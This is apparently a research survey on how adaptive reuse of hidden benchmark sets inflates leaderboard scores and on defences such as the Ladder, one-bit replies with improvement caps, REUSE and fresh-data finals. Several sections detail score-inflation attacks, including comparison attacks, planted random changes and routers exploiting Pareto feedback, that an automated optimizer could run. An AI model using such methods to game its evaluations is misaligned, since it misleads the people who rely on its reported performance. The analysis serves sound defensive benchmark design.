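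The settings in the proof aren't usable on a contest of normal size. For 5,000 items and 1,000 submissions they would require an improvement of about 68 points before the display changed. Hardt notes that they were chosen for the theorem and tests smaller amounts of noise in simulation. Noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n mostly neutralized the majority vote. (Hardt simulated the plain vote with varying numbers of scored lists, because the number that the trick can extract depends on the step.)

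For 5,000 items, 3/√n is 4.2 points, so even this practical version makes a typical published score wrong by several points. When the random noise happens to be high, it also raises the score the next submission must beat, and the entrant may have to improve by much more than the step before the published score changes. That seems a poor trade-off for honest entrants whose improvements are around one point. With 500,000 items the noise would be 0.4 points, which would be acceptable in most contests.

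### One bit and a cap on improvements

Bertran and colleagues' rule returns no score, only "improved" if a model beats the best score so far by any amount and "not improved" otherwise. Before the search starts, the organizer sets a maximum number of queries, T, and a maximum number of improvements, K. The search ends when it reaches either limit.

The cap on improvements does most of the work. Fifty one-bit replies could in principle form 2⁵⁰ different sequences, about 10¹⁵. But the first reply is always "improved", because there is nothing yet to beat, and at most K − 1 of the others can be. For the model at the seventh improvement, the six earlier places to fill after the first reply include its own, so the count is the number of ways to choose 6 positions out of 49, or about 14 million. In general, the model at improvement j has

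N = C(T − 1, j − 1)

possible histories, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Each history leads to one model, so the same counting proof as for leaked bits gives a margin of √(ln(2N/δ)/(2n)), where δ is the share of the accepted failure probability assigned to that improvement.

The table gives the margin, in percentage points, at the last permitted improvement. It assumes 5,000 items and 95% confidence, with the 5% error probability divided equally among the improvements. The last row has no cap on improvements and uses Gallego's formula.

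| Most improvements allowed | 50 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| 20 | 6.1 | 9.9 | 12 |
| 100 | not applicable | 18 | 24 |
| No cap | 6.2 | 26 | 83 |

With a cap of seven, each tenfold increase in queries adds about one point to the margin, which would be only 9.1 points after a million queries. This guarantee covers deliberate attacks and has the same two conditions as the one based on leaked bits. The organizer must also fix both limits in advance, because choosing them after seeing the replies would invalidate the calculation.

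The margin is smaller for accuracies near 100%, because these scores vary less from sample to sample. On CIFAR-10, a small image benchmark where the final model reached about 94%, Bertran and colleagues tightened the interval from 4.7 points on each side to 2.5 below the score and 2.0 above. Across their five classification tasks, the tighter margins ranged from 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the scores on untouched data always fell within them.

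### Agents that searched with one-bit replies

A guarantee is little use if the entrant can't make progress, so Bertran and colleagues tested whether Claude Opus agents could make progress with only one bit of feedback at a time. They used the eight tasks from their other experiments. Each agent edited a training program, trained a model and asked for feedback, receiving the exact score in one condition and a single bit in the other. They ran each condition three times per task.

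The agents that received one-bit replies matched or slightly beat the others on untouched data in all eight tasks. Bertran and colleagues conclude that most of the useful signal is coarse. An agent usually chooses between quite different approaches, such as different model families or training schedules, and a yes or no is enough to tell which is better.

I expect that to be less true late in a long search, when the remaining improvements are small. The one-bit runs had at most 50 queries, and most of the datasets were familiar ones, where a language model can already predict what tends to work. The agents also had the training data and could have held some of it back to compute their own scores, so the one-bit replies weren't necessarily their only guide.

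The instructions were also neutral, telling the agents to try a range of approaches and choose among them by the metric. The experiment shows that agents searching in good faith lose little from one-bit replies. It doesn't test agents that try to extract information from the replies, which is the case the guarantee is meant to cover.

### Testing each change before accepting it

The one-bit rule accepts any improvement, however small, so some of the changes it accepts will have scored better only by luck. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter rule, REUSE, for systems that repeatedly modify themselves and keep whatever scores better. In each round, the system proposes up to K modified versions. The evaluator compares them with the current version on the same hidden items and returns only which one to keep, if any. REUSE is designed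 so that, with 95% probability, every change accepted over the whole run is a real improvement.

Sun and colleagues use a paired sign test, which counts only the items that exactly one of the two versions gets right. If the new version is no better, it should win at most half of these items on average. The test computes the probability that a fair coin, flipped once per item, would produce at least as many wins. If there are 200 such items and the new version wins 123, that probability is about 7 in 10,000.

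The evaluator then has to decide how small that probability must be. A fixed 5% limit would let through many false improvements over hundreds of tests. Dividing 5% by the number of tests isn't enough either, because the system chooses its candidates adaptively. REUSE therefore spreads the 5% over every comparison that could have occurred under any sequence of decisions. In round t, after p accepted changes, each comparison gets

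0.05 × 1/(t(t + 1)) × 1/((p + 1)(p + 2)) ÷ (C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1))

C(t − 1, p) counts the ways to choose the rounds in which the p changes were accepted, and K^p counts the possible winners in those rounds. The remaining factor of K covers the candidates in the current round. The two fractions keep the total over all rounds and histories to at most 5%. Half of each share goes to the sign test and half to a lower bound on the size of the improvement.

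The required evidence grows quickly. The table shows the smallest measured gain, in percentage points, that would pass with eight candidates per round if the two versions disagree on 10% of the items.

| Stage of the search | 2,000 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Round 100, nothing accepted yet | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Round 100, three changes accepted | 5.7 | 2.6 |

Sun and colleagues fault earlier methods, including that of Bertran and colleagues, for overlooking what accept-or-reject decisions reveal. That seems unfair to Bertran and colleagues, whose bound counts those decisions. Their guarantee limits how far a model's score can be from its true value, while REUSE's covers whether each new version is better than the one it replaces.

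Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a dataset for predicting forest type from terrain. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed changes to a prediction program for 200 rounds. They ran each acceptance rule 30 times and counted a change as false if it brought no improvement on 50,000 separate examples. Some of the results with 2,000 evaluation items are below.

| Acceptance rule | Changes accepted per run | False changes in 30 runs | True gain in points | Overstatement in points |
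|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score in each round | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 | 0.43 |
| Elite (search over a population) | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 | 0.47 |
| 5% test on each candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 | 0.31 |
| 5% divided over all tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 | 0.05 |

The share of false changes fell from 20.7% with the Elite rule to zero with REUSE, but false changes did little damage here. Accepting the best score every time led to a final program just as good as REUSE's, and the evaluation set overstated its gain by less than half a point. REUSE mainly gives the organizer a reason to trust each change, which matters more if a false change is hard to undo.

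The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the acceptance rule, because only the REUSE runs kept a draft program. This draft took in changes that looked better on 20,000 development examples before anything was submitted to the evaluation set. REUSE's test is stricter than the evenly divided 5% for most of a 200-round run, yet it accepted more changes, probably because the draft can combine several small gains into one large enough to pass.

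### An attack that needs only comparisons

Gallego proves that one-bit replies can also leak a great deal. The theorem concerns programs that can recognize which test case they are running on and perform better or worse accordingly. It works like this:

1. Sort all possible test cases into m equally likely groups and arrange the groups in pairs.
2. For each pair, submit a program that does better by an amount σ on one group and worse by σ on the other. Ask whether it beats a fixed neutral program.
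3. The reply shows which of the two groups has more cases in the hidden set, since the program gains where there are more cases.
4. At the end, submit a program that does better on the fuller group of every pair and worse on the other.

The final program is no better than the neutral one on fresh data, because each gain on one group is offset by an equal loss on another, equally likely group. On the hidden set, however, its expected advantage is at least (σ/8)√(m/N), where N is the number of hidden cases. In Gallego's simulations, the advantage was about 0.56σ√(m/N), more than four times the guaranteed minimum.

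With 5,000 hidden items and 1,250 groups, the attack needs 625 comparisons and inflates the score by about 0.28σ. That is 2.8 percentage points if σ is 10 points, and 14 if σ is 50 points, its largest possible value.

Gallego's attack doesn't contradict the one-bit rule of Bertran and colleagues, because that rule's guarantee of a margin of about 6 points for 625 queries allows at most seven improvements. In the attack, about half of the 625 replies are "better", and each one gives the entrant information. Gallego also compares every candidate with the same neutral program, while the one-bit rule compares it with the best so far. An attacker could adapt by adding each change to the current best, but would then use up the seven improvements after about 15 queries. It would have learned about only 15 pairs of groups by then, enough to inflate the score by about 0.3 points at the largest σ.

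Without a cap, the attack would work, and the good results with one-bit replies would depend on how the agents behave. Bertran and colleagues' agents weren't trying to attack, and they couldn't see the validation examples. An entrant who submits a list of predictions, however, knows which item each prediction is for.

Requiring a margin for each improvement doesn't fully replace the cap. Sun and colleagues describe an attack on rules that compare each gain with a threshold and return only an accept-or-reject decision. The entrant holds some real improvements in reserve and attaches a random, useless change to each. It adjusts the size of the real improvement so that the evaluator accepts the pair only if the useless change happens to suit the hidden items. After enough acceptances, the entrant combines the useless changes that passed into one candidate that looks like an improvement but isn't.

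They prove that the attack eventually works if the required evidence grows too slowly with the number of accepted changes. Even growth proportional to that number can be too slow. The proof covers a family of simplified rules that doesn't include REUSE itself, but REUSE's requirements grow at about the rate needed to resist the attack.

### Small gains that go unreported

All of these rules make slow, steady progress harder to see. Suppose an entrant finds ten changes that each add 0.3 points. Under a Ladder with a one-point step, none of them would normally change the displayed score when tested alone. If the entrant keeps stacking them, the leaderboard will eventually show most of the total gain. But a simple search program discards every change that brings no visible improvement, so it will never get there.

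The version of the Ladder without a fixed step accepts smaller gains. If a new candidate differs from the best one on 5% of 5,000 items, it must beat the best score by 0.32 points. A true gain of 0.3 points would then pass a little under half the time, assuming the current best score isn't inflated by luck.

A one-bit reply with a cap on improvements reports even tiny gains, but each one uses up a permitted improvement. In Bertran and colleagues' runs on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the final model was the seventh improvement, so the cap ended the search while the agent was still making progress. An entrant who submitted every small improvement would reach the cap sooner and with a smaller total gain.

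More hidden data reduces this drawback. In the Covertype experiment, dividing 5% evenly over all tests allowed a true gain of only 2.35 points with 2,000 hidden items, but 6.90 with 10,000, close to the 7.19 that REUSE reached with 10,000. Entrants can also reduce it by testing small changes on their own data and submitting several at once, as the REUSE runs did with their draft.

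## Reporting scores on several tasks at once

The Ladder and the one-bit rules were designed for leaderboards that rank entries by a single number, but many benchmarks publish more. A language-model leaderboard may have a column for each task, let visitors choose how much each column counts, or display a Pareto front, the set of entries that no other entry beats on every criterion. These formats can all reveal more about the hidden items than one overall score does.

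Suppose a test has 5,000 hidden yes-or-no items, divided evenly among five tasks, and an entrant submits 1,000 lists of random answers. If the leaderboard shows only overall accuracy, the entrant can reverse every list that scored below half and then take a majority vote, which inflates the score by about 14 points. If it shows all five task scores, the entrant can treat each task as a separate 1,000-item test and reverse a list's answers only on the tasks where it scored below half. The majority vote then inflates the score by about 29 points.

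### More ways to set a record

Showing only new records does less to prevent this when there are several criteria. Random candidates soon stop setting records on a single score, but records are much more common with several criteria. The table counts how many of 32,768 randomly scattered candidates set a record, meaning that no earlier candidate beats them on every criterion. It uses a formula from *Multivariate records based on dominance* (2010) for a case where doing well on one criterion tends to mean doing badly on another.

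| Criteria | Expected records | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 630 | 1.9% |
| 3 | 3,900 | 12% |
| 5 | 17,200 | 52% |

The increase is smaller when the criteria are unrelated. Two independent criteria would produce about 61 records.

An entrant who controls one of the criteria can get a candidate onto the front without luck. On a plain front of accuracy against cost, a candidate that is cheaper than all earlier ones joins the front whatever its accuracy. An entrant could submit 1,000 random candidates, each slightly cheaper than the last, and the leaderboard would publish all 1,000 accuracies.

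Automated systems already optimize for places on Pareto fronts. In *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution*, Borthwick (2026) used an AI system to write agents for two public leaderboards that plot quality against cost. The target cost was usually a competitor's price. With 17 submissions, the agents took all five places on one front and six of seven on the other. The system developed them on separate pools of at most 100 training examples, so their success isn't evidence of overfitting.

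### How much data several rankings need

Allouah and Duchi study a leaderboard where a user can choose a new weighting of the criteria after each submission. The organizer must then report the best true score so far under that weighting. Let k be the number of submissions, d the number of criteria, and n the number of hidden items per task that the best possible reporting rule needs. For a fixed accuracy and confidence, they prove that:

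- n grows like log k if d is fixed
- n grows like √k if d is at least a certain multiple of log k

Between these cases, the extra data needed because entrants adapt grows exponentially with d until it reaches the √k level. Going from 1,000 submissions to a million doubles log k but multiplies √k by 32. Even the √k level holds only if the organizer adds carefully chosen noise to the replies. With exact scores, the data needed in the worst case grows in proportion to k.

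A two-task example shows why several weightings make such a difference. The table gives three candidates' error rates, so lower is better.

| Candidate | Task A | Task B | Average of both | Task B only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Candidate 2 beats candidate 1 by 0.1 when both tasks count equally. Candidate 3 would not set a record on that average, but it beats both earlier candidates by at least 0.3 when only Task B counts. Each candidate is therefore the best under some weighting when it arrives.

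Allouah and Duchi define the frontier capacity as the greatest possible length of a sequence of candidates in which each new candidate beats all earlier ones by a fixed margin under some weighting that the leaderboard allows. With a single score between 0 and 1 and a margin of 0.1, the capacity is 11. If users may choose any weighting, the capacity can grow exponentially with the number of criteria.

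An entrant can use a long sequence to get around a rule that reports only the best score:

1. Before submitting anything, the entrant plans a sequence of candidates and a weighting under which each will be the best so far.
2. The entrant adds a small random part to each candidate, such as a few coin-flip answers. Its effect on the score depends on the hidden items but is too small to cancel the planned margin.
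3. The entrant submits the candidate and requests the planned weighting. The candidate is the best so far whether the random part helped or hurt, so the leaderboard reports its score.
4. The entrant subtracts the part of the score it already knew, and learns how well the random part did.

Every submission then returns useful information, as it would on an ordinary leaderboard. In a simulation by Allouah and Duchi with 2,000 hidden items, 36 criteria were enough to reveal how all 4,095 random candidates had performed. At the largest number of submissions, the 90th-percentile error was more than four times the error with one fixed weighting.

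An entrant can still estimate scores when the organizer names only the best candidate. It can submit a candidate with an unknown random part alongside one whose score it can predict, and see which wins. By adjusting the predictable candidate and repeating the comparison, it can narrow down the unknown score. The data needed still grows like √k when there are enough criteria. Naming one winner from a batch of 5,000 candidates, as discussed earlier, reveals much less because the organizer answers once per batch instead of once per comparison.

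### The attack on four language-model benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi also tested how much a Pareto front helps an attacker on real benchmarks. They ran their attack under Pareto feedback, using random routers between two models. They used separate data to choose pairs of models that made different mistakes, and scored the routers from archived results. On HELM Capabilities, for example, the pair was Grok 4 and o3.

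The attacker submitted the same routers under two kinds of feedback, then combined some of them in a final majority vote. Under single-score feedback, it saw a router's overall score only if that score set a new record, as before, and it kept the record setters for the vote. Under Pareto feedback, it saw a router's score on every task unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all tasks and better on at least one. From the routers whose scores it saw, it kept those with an overall score above the midpoint between the two models' scores.

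Each benchmark had 250 trials, with 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others. The table's single-score columns give the results behind the averages mentioned earlier. The score gap, in percentage points, is the 90th percentile of the largest difference between the best published overall score and the best held-out overall score.

| Benchmark | Tasks or categories | Reused items | False winners, Pareto | False winners, single score | Score gap, Pareto | Score gap, single score |
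|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 93.2% | 56.0% | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 88.4% | 76.0% | 10.5 | 7.2 |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 99.2% | 0.8% | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Open LLM | 6 | 1,278 | 100% | 61.2% | 11.9 | 3.5 |
| Average | | | 95.2% | 48.5% | 8.4 | 4.1 |

No final router ranked first on the held-out items in any trial. On HELM Capabilities, the final router built from Pareto feedback ranked 1.3 on average against 68 real models on the reused items, but 5.7 on the held-out ones.

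The difference is clearest on HELM Lite. With single-score feedback, the random routers set only two records across all 250 trials because they almost never beat the best real model, so the attacker had almost nothing to combine. With Pareto feedback, the attacker saw the task scores of about 13,000 routers per trial. LiveBench had many false winners under both kinds of feedback, probably because luck had a large effect with only 204 reused items.

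A cap of five submissions a day would block the full-size attack, because one account would need 18 years to make 32,768 submissions. But under Pareto feedback, the false-winner rate rose quickly over the first submissions and then leveled off, so a much smaller attack could also be effective. An entrant who has stored both models' answers can assemble new routers without running either model again, so an agent could prepare thousands with very little compute.

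### The Frontier Ladder

Allouah and Duchi extend Blum and Hardt's Ladder to several criteria with a rule called the Frontier Ladder. The organizer keeps a list of score profiles, each containing one candidate's score on every task, and handles a new submission as follows:

1. Compute the candidate's score on each task.
2. Find the weighting under which the candidate most improves on the best profile in the list.
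3. Add noise to that improvement. If the result exceeds a set margin, add noise to the candidate's task scores and put them on the list. Otherwise, discard them.
4. Answer the user's request with the best score on the list under the weighting the user chose.

The second step must consider every allowed weighting. Suppose the list has a candidate that is perfect on Task A and always wrong on Task B, and the new candidate is the reverse. The new candidate offers no improvement to a user who asks about Task A, but if the organizer discarded it for that reason, later users who care about Task B would never see the best entry for them.

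The amount of data this rule needs grows roughly with the square root of the frontier capacity, regardless of the number of submissions. That helps when there are few criteria and the target accuracy is coarse, but the settings in the proof are unusable for ordinary test sets. With five tasks, 32,768 submissions, a target error of 5 points and 95% confidence, the proof's limit on the number of list updates is far above the number of submissions, so it gives no protection. If every submission could change the list, keeping the noise in each published task score to one point would take at least 700 million items per task. Allouah and Duchi ask whether a simpler rule could work at realistic sizes.

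They also tried a margin without noise. With single-score feedback, a router's score was published only if it beat every earlier submission's overall score by more than half a point. With Pareto feedback, the router had to beat every earlier submission by that margin under some weighting of the scores. On HELM Capabilities, false winners fell from 56.0% to 8.4% with single-score feedback, but only from 93.2% to 66.8% with Pareto feedback. Larger margins reduced false winners further, but on three of the four benchmarks, very large margins made the published Pareto results less accurate because they also withheld real improvements.

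### Does ordinary development run into this?

To settle the question Allouah and Duchi leave open, researchers would have to trace which published comparisons influenced later models and check whether the resulting gains hold up on fresh data.

Much of the reassuring evidence on test-set reuse comes from experiments with one score per model. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models and compared choosing the best of 30 random configurations by test score with choosing by validation score. On two image benchmarks, using the test score made no difference in 41% and 48% of runs, and the ranking of models barely changed. Each configuration got one accuracy figure, and no configuration depended on earlier scores. The result doesn't show what happens when an agent adapts to several scores per candidate.

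Some AI optimizers already search this way. *GEPA* (2025) describes a prompt optimizer that keeps every candidate with the best score on at least one task, and *optimize_anything* (Agrawal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to program code and agent designs. If an organizer gave such an optimizer a result for every hidden item, each item would be a separate criterion. With 100 items and k = 10,000 candidates, there would be 100 criteria, while log k is only about 9.

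In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) give an AI optimizer per-task feedback on 50 validation tasks. After each round, it is told which tasks its latest edit fixed or broke, but it never sees their content. The researchers warn that this feedback can make validation accuracy overstate test accuracy, and they measure final performance on separate tasks. The system's edits improved results on those tasks too, so an optimizer can make real progress with per-task feedback.

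Direct comparisons of the two kinds of search are still too small to settle the question. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) compared GEPA with an optimizer that accepts changes based on a single score. On a question-answering task with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, GEPA gained 1.3 points on validation data but lost 0.8 on test data, while the single-score optimizer gained 0.8 and lost 6.2. The validation gains were misleading for both, but neither optimizer had evaluated more than 20 candidates on the full validation set, far fewer than in the router attack.

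### Which breakdowns to publish

Hiding every breakdown of the overall score would make a leaderboard less useful. In *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), Jung, Lee and colleagues analyzed about 136,000 votes from LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two models. About 30% of the prompts concerned software development and AI, and the ranking of the models changed with the type of prompt. Someone choosing a model for another purpose could be misled by the overall ranking. *Dynaboard* (2021) addresses this by letting users choose how much each metric counts, so an engineer with a small device can give more weight to memory use and speed.

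An organizer can keep some of this benefit by limiting which comparisons the leaderboard supports. The table gives the largest possible frontier capacity with a one-point margin.

| What users can compare | Largest frontier capacity |
|---|---|
| One overall score | 101 |
| Three fixed weightings | 301 |
| Ten tasks, one at a time | 1,001 |
| Ten tasks, any weighting | can grow exponentially with the number of tasks |

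To get the benefit of the second and third rows, the organizer has to run a separate Ladder for each weighting or task and publish only the score that improved. If the organizer published a candidate's scores on all ten tasks whenever it set a record on one, the entrant would learn much more.

In a contest with a deadline, the organizer can announce the weights in advance, show only the overall score while the contest runs, and publish every task score after submissions close. Readers can then apply any weights they like, and entrants can no longer adapt to the results. The organizer can still award prizes for individual tasks, based on the final set. Entrants who need to know where their system fails can get full breakdowns on separate practice data. A permanent benchmark has no closing date, so offering a few fixed weightings is better than letting readers set their own with sliders.

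Organizers also need to check the contest platform's settings. Codabench's *Yaml Structure* lists an option to hide a leaderboard column, but entrants may still be able to download the file of scores unless the organizer hides that too. If the organizer turns on detailed results, entrants can see them by default. EvalAI's *Challenge configuration* describes three levels of visibility for each part of the test data. The middle level hides an entrant's scores from rivals but still shows them to the entrant, who could use them to overfit.

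## Final rounds on fresh data

The rules so far limit what entrants can learn from hidden data during the search. An organizer can also accept that search scores may be wrong and rank the entries on other data. At a deadline, the organizer freezes the entries, picks finalists and scores each once on items that played no part in the search. The organizer collects, generates or releases these items only after the deadline, whereas with an ordinary private split, entrants often hold the unlabeled final items throughout the contest.

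Finalists can't adapt to items that nobody has seen, so the guarantee for candidates fixed in advance applies again. For 10 finalists, 5,000 items and 95% confidence, the margin is √(ln(2 × 10 / 0.05) / (2 × 5,000)), or 2.4 percentage points. It doesn't depend on how many submissions the entrants made earlier or whether they attacked the feedback set. With 100 finalists, it rises to only 2.9 points.

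The freeze has to cover everything that affects the predictions, including model weights, data preparation code and any random seeds. An entrant who can fix a program after seeing its final score and resubmit it is using the final set as another feedback set.

### System tests in heuristic contests

AtCoder's heuristic contests have used final rounds of this kind for years. A program's score is usually its total over many hidden inputs. A generator makes the inputs from random seeds, so producing fresh data takes computing time but no labeling.

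*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie et al., 2025) describes two AtCoder contest formats. In contests lasting one or two weeks, entrants see provisional scores on 50 to 300 hidden cases, and AtCoder then ranks them using a system test, a separate set of thousands of cases. Contests of about four hours usually have no system test, so the provisional ranking is final. For example, AtCoder (2025) listed a separate system-test task for a ten-day contest in November, but only the problem itself for a four-hour contest that September.

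Topcoder, an American platform, runs similar contests called marathon matches. According to its *Rules & Regulations* for 2025, the system test alone determines the final score.

| Contest | Provisional cases | Final cases | Submission that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder, one to two weeks | 50 to 300 | thousands of new ones | last one that compiled |
| AtCoder, about four hours | 50 to 300 | the same ones | highest scoring, in one published example |
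| Topcoder marathon match | undisclosed | a large undisclosed number | most recent full submission |

The 2026 rules for AtCoder's 66th heuristic contest require the system test to use more inputs than the provisional test, without specifying how many, and to exclude every provisional input.

Computing time is the reason to test only one submission per entrant. Imajuku and colleagues point out that 1,000 cases with a two-second limit take over 30 minutes when run one after another. At that rate, 1,000 programs would take one processor 23 days.

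Counting the last submission also reduces the effect of luck on the final score. If the highest score counts instead, an entrant who submits every five minutes for four hours gets 48 chances. If all 48 programs were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would on average be about 2.2 standard errors too high. AtCoder's *第三回マスターズ選手権* (the third Masters Championship) used the highest score on each task in its team final and let every team member submit separately, which increases the effect of luck.

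The drawback is that an entrant can lose by uploading the wrong version last. An agent that submits automatically until the deadline has to save its final submission for the program it trusts most. If submissions must be 30 minutes apart, it needs to plan for this at least half an hour before the deadline.

### Phases, and events after the deadline

Machine learning contests often have a development phase with feedback and then a final phase on new test data. In COSAS, a contest on the medical-imaging platform Grand Challenge, the first task received 59 submissions in the preliminary phase and 18 in the final one. The second task received 74 and 23.

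A phase called "final" may still allow entrants to optimize against its test set. WSSS4LUAD, another contest on Grand Challenge, received 263 submissions in its validation phase and 1,188 in its test phase. If entrants saw their test scores and could submit again, they could use those scores to tune their entries, so the scores need the same caution as those from any other phase that gives feedback.

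Forecasting contests can score entries on events that happen after the deadline. Nobody can leak, look up or train on answers that don't exist yet, so this works even against an agent with web access and many accounts. In Kaggle's yearly contest on the US college basketball tournament, for example, entrants submit a probability for every possible pairing before the games begin.

A drawback of fresh data is that answers may come slowly and be few in number. A knockout tournament of 64 teams, for example, has 63 games. If two entrants pick different winners in 15% of the games, one needs a lead of almost 10 percentage points in accuracy to be two standard errors ahead. If 1,000 forecasters each had a true accuracy of 70% and made independent errors, the top one would score about 19 points above their true accuracy by luck.

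A contest about daily demand at hundreds of shops would provide far more answers. But the same weather and holidays affect many shops, so their answers, like the trading positions discussed earlier, give less information than the same number of independent ones. The organizer should also close entries before any part of the outcome is known, because an entrant who forecasts a month's rainfall on the 15th already knows how much fell in the first two weeks.

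### AI agents on provisional and hidden cases

ALE-Bench turns 40 past AtCoder contests into a test for AI agents, with a "lite" version of 10. An agent can run its programs without limit on a public set, which has 50 cases in the full version and 5 in the lite one. It can also generate more cases with AtCoder's tool. The agent can request the private evaluation only once, which ends the session. The private cases are those that decided the original contest, except that the lite version uses a tenth of them for long contests.

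The benchmark converts each private result into a performance number, usually between 0 and 3,500, based on where the program would have ranked among the human entrants. ALE-Agent, built by Imajuku and colleagues, wrote about 1,000 programs per problem and averaged 1,879 on the lite version, which put it in the top 6.8% of human entrants.

Later systems improved on this. *KAPSO* (2026) reports an average of 1,909. Its system ran each accepted program several times on the public cases and averaged the scores, so that one lucky run would not decide the choice. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) reports 1,923.5. With so few contests, these three averages are too close to rank the systems. *Organon* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own search method as it works. On all ten problems, the agent had the best private result of the methods compared, and its average was 20.5% higher than that of EvoX,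 an earlier search program.

The best agents now beat the best human entrants on private cases. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) compares groups of agents given different values, such as openness or conservation, in a polygon-drawing contest. The openness group outscored the contest's winning program on the 150 official private cases.

Agents have won live contests too. In December 2025, ALE-Agent came first in a four-hour AtCoder contest against 804 people. Sakana AI, which developed it, reports that it made 4,773 calls to language models and cost about $1,300 in total. If this contest followed the usual four-hour format, the ranking came from the provisional cases. But ALE-Agent took first place with its first submission, two hours in, before any feedback could have influenced its program.

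For the 2026 world finals, AtCoder required a system test on new inputs. An OpenAI system won by a wide margin, after coming second the year before. Because the inputs were new, overfitting to the provisional ones can't explain the win. Przemysław Dębiak, the 2025 champion, guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its score, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

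### Public gains that disappeared

A strong average can hide individual searches that went wrong. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) took programs that four search systems had tuned on the public cases of the ten lite problems, with 100 search steps per run, and scored each run's successive best programs on the private cases. The table shows how private performance changed from the starting program to the final one.

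| Search system | Runs | Improved | Lost up to 200 points | Lost more than 200 | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

As many runs got worse on the private cases as got better. Most of the losses were under 70 points, which is small on a scale of 3,500, but three runs lost 489, 1,610 and 1,995 points. A loss that large may come from a program that crashes or runs out of time on some private input, since in some of AtCoder's contests a single invalid answer reduces the whole score to zero. An agent could look for such failures beforehand by generating a few hundred extra inputs.

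*ShinkaEvolve* reports more reassuring evidence. It ran the five programs with the best public scores on the private cases and kept the best private result for each problem. This raised the average only from 1,923.5 to 1,927.0, and the paper concludes that there was no significant evidence of overfitting. The test shows that the choice among the top five made little difference to the score. It is weaker evidence about overfitting, because the leading programs in this kind of search are often closely related. If one relies on a quirk of the public cases, the others probably do too. Pelleriti and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each result with the starting program.

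Sakana AI's *ALE-Bench Leaderboard* (2026) also reduces the effect of luck. In one of its settings, it generates 15 answers per model and enters the one with the median score on 50 local cases, rather than the best. This estimates the model's typical performance, though an entrant trying to win would not pick the median.

### A first round that doesn't resemble the final

In 2017, Kaggle hosted a contest for the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity, to identify fish in photos taken on fishing boats. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 61*, several entrants overfitted their models to validation data that represented the task poorly.

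Photos from one fishing boat share a deck, a camera position and often a typical catch. A model can therefore score well by recognizing the boat when the test includes boats from the training data, but this shortcut fails on other boats. A final round on fresh data reveals the problem too late for entrants to fix it, and every finalist may depend on the same shortcut.

To prevent this, the organizer can hold out some boats for feedback and others for the final, as with the new people discussed earlier. If there aren't enough boats for both, the organizer should at least announce that the final will use new ones, so that entrants can hold out boats in their own tests.

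The final round also has to run on machines that match those used in the provisional round. In an early heuristic contest, AtCoder found that some programs ran slightly slower in the system test than in the provisional one and exceeded the time limit, so it judged those programs again. Optimizers tend to use all the time they are allowed, so a small slowdown can make a leading program fail.

### Good entries that miss the final

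AtCoder runs a system test for every entrant. An organizer who can run only a few final evaluations, however, has to choose finalists by their earlier scores, which can exclude the best entry.

*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) describes a contest for AI agents in which one entry scored 45.45 in the public phase and 63.64 in the hidden phase, where it finished ahead of several entries that had beaten it by 18 points in public. A shortlist of the top public scorers would have left it out. The paper attributes the reversal to the public score, which could not separate the leaders (several tied at 72.73) and so rewarded tuning to the public tasks over robustness.

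Luck could explain it just as well. The three scores equal 5, 7 and 8 out of 11, so the test sets were probably very small. With 11 tasks and a 60% success rate, the standard error is about 15 percentage points.

The same thing happens with larger sets when there are many entries. Suppose 1,000 entries have true accuracies that vary with a standard deviation of 0.57 points, and the organizer scores them on 5,000 feedback items, as in the earlier example. The entry with the highest true accuracy would typically rank around 12th, and a shortlist of ten would include it slightly less than half the time.

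This matters less than it seems to, because the shortlist usually contains something almost as good. The best of the ten would be about 1.7 points above the average of all entries, compared with 1.8 for the best of the 1,000. The organizer then has to identify the best of the ten. The table shows how far above average the winner would truly be if the organizer picks the entry with the highest score on the fresh items.

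| Finalists | 5,000 fresh items | 20,000 fresh items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 points | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 30 | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| all 1,000 | 1.3 points | 1.6 points |

Adding fresh items helps more than lengthening the shortlist. With 5,000 items, admitting everyone to the final round is slightly worse than admitting ten, because the organizer then ignores the information in the feedback scores.

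These figures apply when no feedback scores have been inflated. An entrant who submits several candidates under different names and inflates each score by 10 points could take every place on the shortlist. The final round would reveal the inflation, but the entries with accurate scores would already have been eliminated. The organizer can prevent this by allowing one finalist per verified team and choosing the finalists on a selection set that hasn't been used for feedback.

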